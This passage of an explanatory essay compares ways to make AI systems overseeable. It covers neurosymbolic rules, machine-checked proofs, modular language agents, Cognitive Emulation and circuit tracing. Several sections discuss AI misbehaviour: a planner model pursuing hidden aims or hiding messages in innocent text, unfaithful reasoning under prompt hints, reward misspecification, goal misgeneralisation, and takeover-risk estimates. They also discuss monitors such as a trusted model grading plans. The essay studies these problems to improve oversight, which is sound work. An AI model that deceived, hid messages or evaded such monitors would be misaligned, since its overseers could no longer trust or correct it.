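Two combinations add up to 8, so its probability is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the system answers 8. If an overseer sees that the first digit is a 4, they can set the probability of 4 for that digit to 1. The probability of 9 then rises to 0.8, and the system changes its answer to 9. The overseer never has to check the addition, because the system can't give 3 and 5 any total other than 8, whatever the network outputs.

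The rules also let the network learn without the digit labels that a concept bottleneck requires. Suppose a training example gives only the correct total, 8. The pair 3 and 5 accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62 probability of that total, or about 90%. Training therefore pushes the probability of a 3 in the first image up from 0.7 towards 0.9, and that of a 5 in the second from 0.8 towards 0.9. Over many examples, the network can learn to recognise digits from the totals alone. But Marconato and colleagues warn that a network can also learn "reasoning shortcuts", which produce correct answers from wrong symbols.

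Marconato and colleagues also use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a pedestrian and an independent probability of 0.5 to a red light, the probability that the car must stop is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training can change these two probabilities, but it can't make the result lower than either of them. Designers can also use formal verification to check that the car always stops when the pedestrian symbol is present.

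This guarantee applies only to the symbols, which may misrepresent the street. If the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to a pedestrian in plain view and detects no red light, the car can drive on without violating the rule as the system represents it. An overseer therefore still has to compare the symbols with what the camera recorded.

Keeping rules outside the network makes them easier to change. Schuler and colleagues propose storing them in numbered versions and recording which version applied to each decision. A company that began requiring approval for first-class tickets could add the rule, test it on past decisions, and restore the old version if something went wrong, all without retraining the network. Schuler and colleagues cite DeepProbLog as evidence that people can build systems with such explicit interfaces, but add that existing systems mostly serve particular domains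 and take substantial expertise to deploy.

### Proof checkers

A symbolic part can also check a network's reasoning afterward. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A language model writes a proof, and if the checker returns an error, the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they invent. The checker is a small, verified program, and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it.

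Recent work has applied this at a scale people couldn't manage by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. A proof can cover every possible input, while such tests can cover only a sample.

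EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel, or core program, checked them. The work took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic notes that formal verification has historically required years of expert effort. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

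No overseer could read all of these proofs. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, refers to a billion lines of Rocq. The guarantee is the same at either length because it rests on the kernel, the stated property and the model of the computer, which people can examine without reading the proofs. The difference in size between a proof and the statement it proves is even clearer in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude wrote 13 million lines in another proof language, Lean, to prove the one-line statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2.

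The checker verifies the finished proof, but the proof doesn't show why Claude tried one approach before another or what it did in its failed attempts. Checking the proof is enough for an overseer who wants to block faulty proofs. It is much less useful to one who wants to predict how the network will behave on its next task or find out why it wrote a piece of code the way it did.

The guarantee also covers only the stated property. Suppose the ticket assistant's selector is proved never to book a train that arrives after the recorded deadline. A selector that always buys the most expensive early ticket has this property, and so does one that never buys anything. The owner could also require the selector to book a train whenever one qualifies, and to choose only the cheapest that does. A proof of all three properties would rule out both faults, but it couldn't show that the recorded deadline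 is the one the traveller meant.

The library proofs have similar limits. EconoTimes points out that they apply to particular entry points, in a model of a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running with Linux on a processor design called RISC-V. They don't rule out other bugs, since a function could return the wrong number and still exit normally. Where Claude patched a library before proving the property, the proof covers the patched code, not the version people were already using.

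Even a correct proof of the right property depends on the software underneath. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes examined a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Tests with generated inputs found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code whose correctness the proof assumed.

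In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, which means deciding what to prove, how to model the software, and which assumptions to make. They think this work is useful even before a proof is complete, because people and models have to state their assumptions to formalise a program. They cite Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who got 16 sets of bug fixes by asking a model to formalise one software package. Reviewing a specification is a far more realistic task for an overseer than reading millions of lines of proof, but a checker will also accept a proof of a badly chosen property.

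### Moral constraints in a separate module

Moral requirements are harder to specify than the absence of crashes. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose handling them in a separate symbolic module. They object to agents that combine their goals and moral constraints in a single learned policy, because people then can't inspect, challenge or test the constraints separately. Their architecture, GRACE, can surround an agent of almost any design, including a language model.

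GRACE has three modules. The Moral Module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent and chooses a specific action that serves its goals within those limits. The Guard blocks the action if it isn't a permitted type. Outside the system, a Moral Advisor, such as a person or an expert committee, can object to a decision, state what the agent should have done, and give a reason.

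Each rule connects a fact to a type of action that the fact favours, and a priority order settles some conflicts between rules. Jahn and colleagues describe a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private data, and it must follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second rule taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private and they have expressed no wish, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect the location. The assistant can't send help without revealing it, so it does nothing.

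The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module compares the objection with the permissions it had issued, which allowed the assistant to do nothing, so the fault was in the rules. If they had not allowed this, the fault would have been in the assistant's choice and the Guard's failure to block it. The module adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above privacy. Anyone can read the new rule and its rank, whereas a network trained on the same feedback would contain no comparable record.

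Suppose a patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rules now support both reporting the risk and following the patient's wish, without ranking one above the other. GRACE permits either action and lets the Decision-Making Module choose. If the module proposes a phone call, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. But the most consequential decision in the example, whether to call at all, is left to the original agent, whose reasoning may be unreadable. Because the rules are explicit, a reviewer could notice the missing priority before any patient wrote such a message, and the advisor could supply it.

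As with the car, the rules work only if the symbols are right. The system has to recognise that a message expresses a foreseeable risk of harm. If a patient describes the same plan indirectly and the system misses it, the third rule never applies. Jahn and colleagues accept that the Guard may need neural components to interpret what it observes, and that in some settings it can only estimate whether an action is permissible.

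GRACE's rules may also share a weakness with MYCIN's. Jahn and colleagues treat the fact that triggers a rule as the reason for the action, so the record shows that the assistant reported a risk because it was foreseeable. MYCIN's tetracycline rule likewise stated the patient's age but omitted the damage to teeth that made age relevant. The reasons the advisor provides determine whether a GRACE rule contains enough information for someone to judge an exception.

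Jahn and colleagues are still developing the full GRACE system, but they have two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance and increase computation, how reliably agents follow them in new situations, and how well the system learns from real overseers' advice. GRACE shows how designers could make moral constraints readable and correctable, but we don't yet know how often an agent would obey them.

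## The case for language-model agents with readable memory and plans

Soar and GRACE can act only on facts that someone has encoded as symbols. A modular LLM agent instead stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences, so it can accept a request for "a reasonable price without too early a start" without first translating it into symbols, and still leave a written record. Supporters argue that people can oversee such an agent by reading and editing those sentences.

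### Memory, actions and the decision cycle

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything it uses has to be in its parameters or in the prompt, the text it receives for that call. A modular LLM agent adds a program that stores text between calls, builds each prompt from it, and converts the model's reply into an action. CoALA, the framework by Sumers and colleagues, divides what the agent stores into four memories:

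| Memory | Contents | Example in the ticket assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision | The request and the four trains |
| Episodic | Past events | "The 11:40 was cancelled on 3 March" |
| Semantic | General facts | "The traveller dislikes leaving before 7:00" |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things | The program's code and the model's parameters |

A person can read the first three memories but only the code in the fourth, because the model's parameters are not legible. Sumers and colleagues recommend using code sparingly because it is brittle and covers only situations the designer anticipated. Following that advice makes an agent more flexible but leaves more of each decision to the parameters.

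The agent interacts with the world through external actions, such as fetching a timetable or paying for a ticket. Its internal actions affect only its memories. Retrieval copies text from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the language model to add new text to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

A full decision cycle has four steps. Suppose the traveller wants to reach Lyon before noon at a reasonable price. The assistant retrieves the note about the cancellation and proposes two actions, buying the 10:55 for €62 or the 11:40 for €48. To evaluate them, the model might write that the 11:40 is cheaper but less reliable and rate it 6 out of 10, against 7 for the 10:55. The program selects the higher rating and executes the purchase. If a one-day strike caused the cancellation, the owner can delete the note and rerun the cycle.

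The steps resemble Soar's, but the proposals and evaluations come from a language model instead of rules, and anything in the model's prompt can influence them. The model also samples its reply, so the same prompt can produce a rating of 6 on one run and 8 on the next.

Many agents skip some of the steps of proposing, evaluating and selecting an action. Of the systems that Sumers and colleagues surveyed in 2023, Tree of Thoughts applies all three steps to several lines of reasoning, but most were closer to ReAct, which reasons once and then generates a single action. The log of a ReAct-like agent contains an action and a reason for it but no rejected alternatives, so an overseer can't see how close the decision was.

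Separate memories also let designers restrict what an agent can change, which protects the system even when nobody is reading the records. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a shop assistant that can read and write records of its conversations with customers but can only read the product catalogue and its own code. They consider changes to procedural memory especially risky because an agent that rewrites its code could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

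### The residents of Smallville

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built one of the best-known systems of this kind in 2023. Their "generative agents" live in a simulated town called Smallville. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use them as their main example in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*.

Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. As it moves around the town, the program adds its observations to a "memory stream", a growing list of sentences. At intervals the program prompts the language model to draw general conclusions from these memories, such as "I like to ski now", and stores those too. Each day the model drafts a plan from the most relevant memories and revises it as events unfold. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up planning to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for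 their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

The goal, the plan and the conversations are in Sam Moore's files, so an observer can explain his day without examining the model. Predicting his day is harder, because the memory stream is too long to fit into every prompt and the program must choose which memories to include. Sumers and colleagues describe how it chooses by combining scores for recency, importance and relevance. A fixed rule determines recency, the model rates importance, and relevance comes from comparing numerical representations of the texts.

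Suppose the ticket assistant adds up three such scores, each between 0 and 1, and has room for one memory. The note about the cancelled train gets 0.2 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.7 for relevance, or 1.7. A note from yesterday about the good coffee on the 11:40 gets 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, or 1.8, so only the coffee note enters the prompt. An owner who had read both notes would expect the assistant to account for the cancellation, but the model never receives that note. As with activation in ACT-R, numbers determine which readable facts are retrieved, so the owner also needs a log of what each prompt contained.

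### From stored sentences to safer agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that modular LLM agents, which they call "language agents", reduce the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. They define this as an existential catastrophe that happens because people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can make and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They set aside catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

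Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first premise is that a language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in files. Their second is that the agent's behaviour follows from those sentences, because the program passes them to the model, which plans accordingly. People could then predict the agent from its goals and beliefs, much as they predict each other. The argument only requires the agent to behave as though it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. They conclude that three problems become easier to handle.

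One problem is reward misspecification, in which the reward that developers use in training fails to capture what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent doesn't need such a reward, because its user can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense rules out flipping the brick.

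In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Researchers trained agents to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a setting with few chests and many keys, the agents kept collecting keys for their own sake. A user can tell a language agent that it needs keys only for opening chests.

The third problem is uninterpretability. An overseer can read a language agent's goal and plan even though the network that wrote the plan remains opaque. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with people, whose actions we explain by their reasons without understanding their neurons. They accept that language agents may do little for the study of networks' inner mechanisms, and claim only that such agents offer a way around the problem.

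The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is an empirical claim. The models that Somov and colleagues tested often failed to follow an edited record. An agent that behaves this way has readable goals and beliefs, but they don't reliably determine what it does.

The first two benefits also depend on the contrast Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw between language agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning, but an agent can be both. Sumers and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the ways to update the model inside a language agent, and developers now routinely use it to train language models for agent work. The resulting agent has a goal written in English and a model shaped by rewards. If training rewarded completed purchases, the ticket assistant's model might learn to buy something whenever it could, while the goal file still contained "lowest fare before noon".

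Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that language models trained on human approval tend to tailor answers to the views they expect the user to hold. They also cite InstructGPT, which was trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions but also explained how to steal without getting caught. Developers who write goals in English don't have to design a reward for every new task, but misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals can still affect how the model interprets what they write.

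Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require practical skill or experimentation, and suggest adding modules that use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks, such as operating a particular tool. A module trained this way only to fill in payment forms would still be directed by a plan that people can read. The suggestion doesn't help when the model that writes the plan has itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

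### Hidden aims and misleading sentences

A language model might also develop goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent that uses a future "GPT-10" to plan a Valentine's Day party, and the model writes a plan that secretly serves its own goals. They give two reasons why this is less worrying than it sounds. First, nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent or how that agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and couldn't tell which answers would steer the agent. Second, the model's parameters don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

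The first reason no longer fits common practice. Developers often tell a model that it is acting as an agent, list the tools it can use, and train it on agent tasks. The second reason is stronger, because a scheme that has to adapt from day to day needs some record, though a constant preference, such as a slight bias towards one rail operator, doesn't. The model could also hide a message in innocent-looking text.

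Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest several safeguards. Developers could improve an agent's memory and tools while keeping an older, better understood model for its reasoning. A trusted model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for effectiveness and danger, and the program could block any plan that failed. Or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. Requiring agreement would catch random errors, but all ten copies would share any bias in the model, such as a preference for one operator. A different model is more likely to detect that bias, if the plan contains enough information to reveal it.

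Even if an agent has no hidden aims, the sentences may not give the real reasons for an action. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is (B)", led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss this experiment and reply that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts.

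The first reply depends on the designer controlling the whole prompt. But the ticket assistant's prompts also include text from booking sites, and a banner that calls one operator "travellers' favourite" is this kind of hint. The GPT-4 result is encouraging but covers only one model from 2023 and one type of bias.

Testers could decode some mismatches between words and meaning. If the planner's choice between "before noon" and "before 12:00" encodes a preference for one operator, a tester could swap the phrases, hold everything else fixed, and see the operator change. If the code is stable, enough such tests would yield a translation that makes the record readable again. But it would be difficult to know which phrases to test, and a code that changed with context would be much harder to decode.

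A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay pointed out that people plan with beliefs and desires they have never put into words, and asked how much of this an agent could capture in text. The reader also asked what would happen when the world changed in ways the model lacked the concepts to reason about. Waiting for people to develop those concepts and then retraining the model might be too slow.

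The later version of the paper answers the second question with a deliberately extreme case. A language agent controls a mining submersible on the seabed, out of contact with its owners, and meets an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent could reason about the creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". They concede that it might dangerously continue mining, but say a human might do the same, and they expect the agent's reasoning to remain readable. Readable reasoning would help the owners understand afterwards what went wrong, but it couldn't help them stop the mining while they had no contact with the submersible.

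### The tenfold reduction in risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the rise of language agents should cut estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe, given AGI, by roughly a factor of ten. They start from a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. They then lower the first three, once by large amounts and once by modest ones:

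| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than comparable unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

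They lower the first probability because developers can state goals in plain language. They also lower the second, though by less, because they think language agents would seek power in response to fewer inputs. They lower the third because people, or AI systems weaker than an AGI, could read an agent's plans and disable it before it gained much power.

The large cuts reduce the risk about 200-fold and the modest ones about fivefold. The headline factor of ten is therefore a judgement between the two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the figures as illustrations and say they find precise probabilities hard to assign.

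The cuts also share an assumption, because setting goals and detecting dangerous plans are easy only if the agent's sentences govern what it does. If there is a 50% chance that they don't, and Carlsmith's 10% risk estimate applies unchanged in that case, the overall risk is at least 5%, however safe language agents are otherwise. A tenfold reduction requires about 90% confidence that the sentences govern what the agent does.

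Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect AGI to take the form of language agents, because these plan better than rival designs, are easier to use, and suit customers and governments that want explanations. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a much stronger model might hold its whole long-term memory in one prompt, or even simulate the memories and the decision cycle inside its network, with no written steps. They thought these extremes unlikely in the near term, but if developers moved in that direction, they would lose the readable files that the safety argument relies on.

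### Building in more restrictions

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly describe benefits that they think language agents already have. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd made a related case for what he called language model cognitive architectures. He expected memory and deliberate planning to make language models more capable, which would lead companies to build such agents whether or not they cared about safety. He argued that developers could then add checks with little extra effort, such as having a separate model review each plan before the agent carries it out.

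Proposals for "safety-first" cognitive architectures instead start with the goal of making AI easier to oversee. In Eric Drexler's open agency model, different AI systems or people propose plans, evaluate and choose among them, carry them out, and assess the results. David Dalrymple's more ambitious version would test plans against a detailed model of the world. Designers in this tradition also want to limit what each component can remember, learn about and do, and to keep knowledge in an external store that people can inspect.

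A ticket assistant that follows Herd's approach would be an ordinary agent with a reviewer attached. In a safety-first version, one model would propose trains without access to payment, another would compare them without contacting the booking site, the owner would choose, and a short program would pay. No model could complete a purchase by itself. This limits the damage from a model with bad aims even if what it writes is misleading, which readable files alone don't do. The safety-first version also needs more model calls and more of the owner's time. Herd's version is easier to add to products that companies already want to sell, but it relies more on the reviewer.

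### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, went further in February 2023 with a proposal called Cognitive Emulation, which would restrict the model calls themselves as well as the program around them. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone understanding why "Magic", and proposed using as little of it as possible and tracking every place where it remained. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers mark sections of code that lack the usual safety guarantees as "unsafe".

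Conjecture wanted to build a system that solves problems by the same kind of reasoning as people, such as one that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The system wouldn't need to copy the brain. A module could contain a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it behaved as its description implied and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture hoped that builders could then predict the limits of a system's abilities and keep them near the human level, where existing laws and institutions have some experience of preventing harm. As a test, it suggested that replacing the people in an organisation with these systems should not drastically change how the organisation behaves.

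Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turns this into four restrictions: no unlimited scaling of models, no autonomous agents or swarms of them, no large black boxes, and no end-to-end training of a system's whole behaviour. It lists agents built on a powerful general model as part of the "risky default path", whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would count many such agents as a safety improvement. The two sides disagree about how much a readable plan is worth when an opaque model wrote it.

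Competition is a problem for this approach. Conjecture conceded that its route to AGI would be slower. It noted that the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by itself, is in a sense simpler than Deep Blue, which required much specialised human work, and is also much stronger. Conjecture also accepted that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence, which it regarded as the purpose of the design. A developer who ignores the restrictions could therefore overtake one who follows them, unless customers or governments insist on systems that people can understand.

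Outsiders also couldn't judge whether the plan would work, because Conjecture withheld most technical details for fear that competitors would use them to build more powerful AI. One reader questioned the claim that people know how to build safe systems out of human-level parts, pointing to companies that race to develop AI despite the dangers. Thousands of human-level modules working quickly and in parallel might achieve things no human organisation could, so limiting what each module can do doesn't limit what the whole system can do.

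By the end of 2024 the company had built some tools. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, describe Tactics, a platform for writing and running programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for the same purpose. One of their examples is a single line:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

The line shows where the program uses a model, what output it requests, and where the answer goes, but not why the model picks an otter. Conjecture proposed this bookkeeping in 2023. It makes opaque steps easy to find but doesn't explain them.

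Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that much work remained. They called CTAC an "early proof of concept" and said their debugging tools weren't ready for wider release. They also wanted to train an "empty" language model that would learn patterns of reasoning but no facts, so that developers could add knowledge piece by piece and check what the model inferred from each addition. That was too expensive, so they worked on predicting how smaller amounts of training would change existing models. Cognitive Emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases. They reported a fair amount of work on it but introduced the discussion as speculation.

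The roadmap also gives an example of how a system made of readable parts can become unmanageable. Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes short programs for new skills and saves them to reuse. People can read each program, and Leahy and Alfour propose checking them before, during and after they run. But alongside sensible skills such as *craftChest*, Voyager accumulated ones like *mineFiveCoalOresV2*, which is too specific to be much use elsewhere. An overseer of a large library would have to work out which of many overlapping programs the agent was likely to use.

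There is little later public information. On an undated product page, *Tactics*, Conjecture seeks business partners for the platform, calls it "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation", and promises that users can review every step. None of these accounts describes a general system whose limits Conjecture had shown it could predict, so the central claim has not been publicly tested. Leahy led the company until 2026, according to his Wikipedia article. ControlAI's page on him lists him as the organisation's US executive director, working on policy responses to superintelligent AI.

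## The case for a single trained network inspected afterwards

Conjecture accepted that a developer who ignored its restrictions might overtake one who followed them. Critics of designed modules expect this to happen usually, because designs that learn from data keep improving as computers get cheaper, while hand-built designs level off. They add that developers who give up explicit modules can still inspect their systems, because researchers can study the internals of a trained network.

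### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that although the price of computation keeps falling, researchers usually plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as the main way to improve a system. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it, chiefly search and learning, overtake hand-designed ones. Sutton accepts that a system could in principle combine both approaches, but observes that researchers who spend time on one neglect the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

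Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers dropped their hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes in favour of deep neural networks. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop "building in how we think we think".

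Dividing a ticket assistant into a planner, a memory and a selector builds in its designers' assumptions about how the task divides. If the division is wrong or incomplete, it limits what the assistant can learn. A single network might learn to find better trains by considering the return journey at the same time, but a planner whose record has no field for the return journey can't pass that information on.

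The essay doesn't discuss oversight, but critics of modules can extend its argument to it. The most capable systems need the most oversight. If those systems are end-to-end networks, techniques that work only on explicit modules will help people oversee only the weaker ones. An owner gains little from a ticket assistant they can inspect if everyone else uses an opaque one that finds better fares.

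Sutton's cases come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as winning games or transcribing words. Nobody had to inspect or correct those systems while they ran, so the cases don't show what happens when customers or regulators want readability. Sutton also allows some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

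The argument therefore applies most directly to Soar's hand-written rules and to concept bottlenecks with a fixed list of concepts. It applies less to a modular LLM agent, which improves whenever developers train a better language model and whose design restricts only what passes between the calls. The standard for "hand-designed" also varies. Sutton counts Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, as a victory for general methods, while Conjecture used it as its example of specialised human work.

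### Finding features in a trained network

Developers can record every number inside a network while it runs, but the recording doesn't show what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how those numbers produce the network's behaviour. Single neurons are often a poor place to start, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this happens because of superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

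*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that Anthropic researchers applied to a small 18-layer language model and to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer's attention components move information between positions in the text, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which later components read.

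The procedure begins by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of "features". At each layer it computes the features' activations as

a = JumpReLU(W x),

where x is the residual stream, W is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Weighted sums of the active features give an estimate ŷ of each MLP's output y. Training reduces

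loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty.

The first term makes the estimate accurate. The penalty keeps most features inactive, so each one may stand for a single concept. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. Its estimates had an error of about 11.5%.

Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. These labels are hypotheses. For example, a feature that responds strongly to "noon", "12:00" and "midday" probably represents the time of day, but it could instead represent lunch.

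### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of features, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. To trace one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and run a single prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's influence on another is a simple product:

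A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the later feature t. The total input to t is the sum of a(s) × w(s→t) over the earlier features.

Suppose a booking network has a feature for "arrives too late", with a threshold of 1. When the network evaluates the 14:20 train, a feature for "afternoon arrival" has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.9. A feature for "deadline is noon" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0. The sum is 1.9, which is above the threshold, so "arrives too late" becomes active. The researcher can now predict that switching off "deadline is noon" should reduce the sum to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so "arrives too late" should no longer count against the 14:20.

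Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a pruning step keeps only the features and connections that most influence the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. To test the graph, the researchers suppress or strengthen some of the remaining features, which nobody designed, in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

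In one example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and opens a bracket with the letter N, and the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG".

How much of the model's behaviour such graphs explain depends on the measure. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder's version of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the error terms, the outputs always match, so Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence in the graph comes from features. In one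 graph they present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output ran back through features to the words of the prompt. The other 39% began in error terms, which are unexplained. The same graph scored 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained steps.

The interventions also gave mixed results. When the researchers removed one feature, the graph's predicted effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects in the original model. The two models responded similarly one layer after a change but diverged more in later layers. An overseer who edited the "deadline is noon" feature early in a network would therefore have less confidence in the predicted booking than in the predicted next step.

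Because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it can trace what information moved from one place in the text to another, but it can't show why the model attended to the place the information came from. That is much of what an overseer needs to know to understand how the network chooses. If the booking network chose the 11:40, the graph might trace the choice back to that train's line in the timetable without showing why the network attended to that line rather than the one above it.

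Researchers are still improving the method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons can describe a circuit as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. Researchers could therefore trace circuits in the original network, avoiding the errors a substitute introduces, though they would still have to label the neurons.

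Researchers also lack a fully reliable way to tell which of two proposed circuits is better. The usual test measures faithfulness, which is how well the model's output is preserved when the activity outside the circuit is replaced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method that produced the circuits, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. Researchers also use this score to search for circuits, so it can lead them to the wrong one.

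### Training a network to be easier to read

Developers can accept the bitter lesson and still influence the structure a network learns. They let training determine what the network computes, but add a constraint that should make the trained network easier to break down into parts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and limited their connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

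They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

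The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the type from the second. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything except this circuit, but did it badly when they removed only the circuit.

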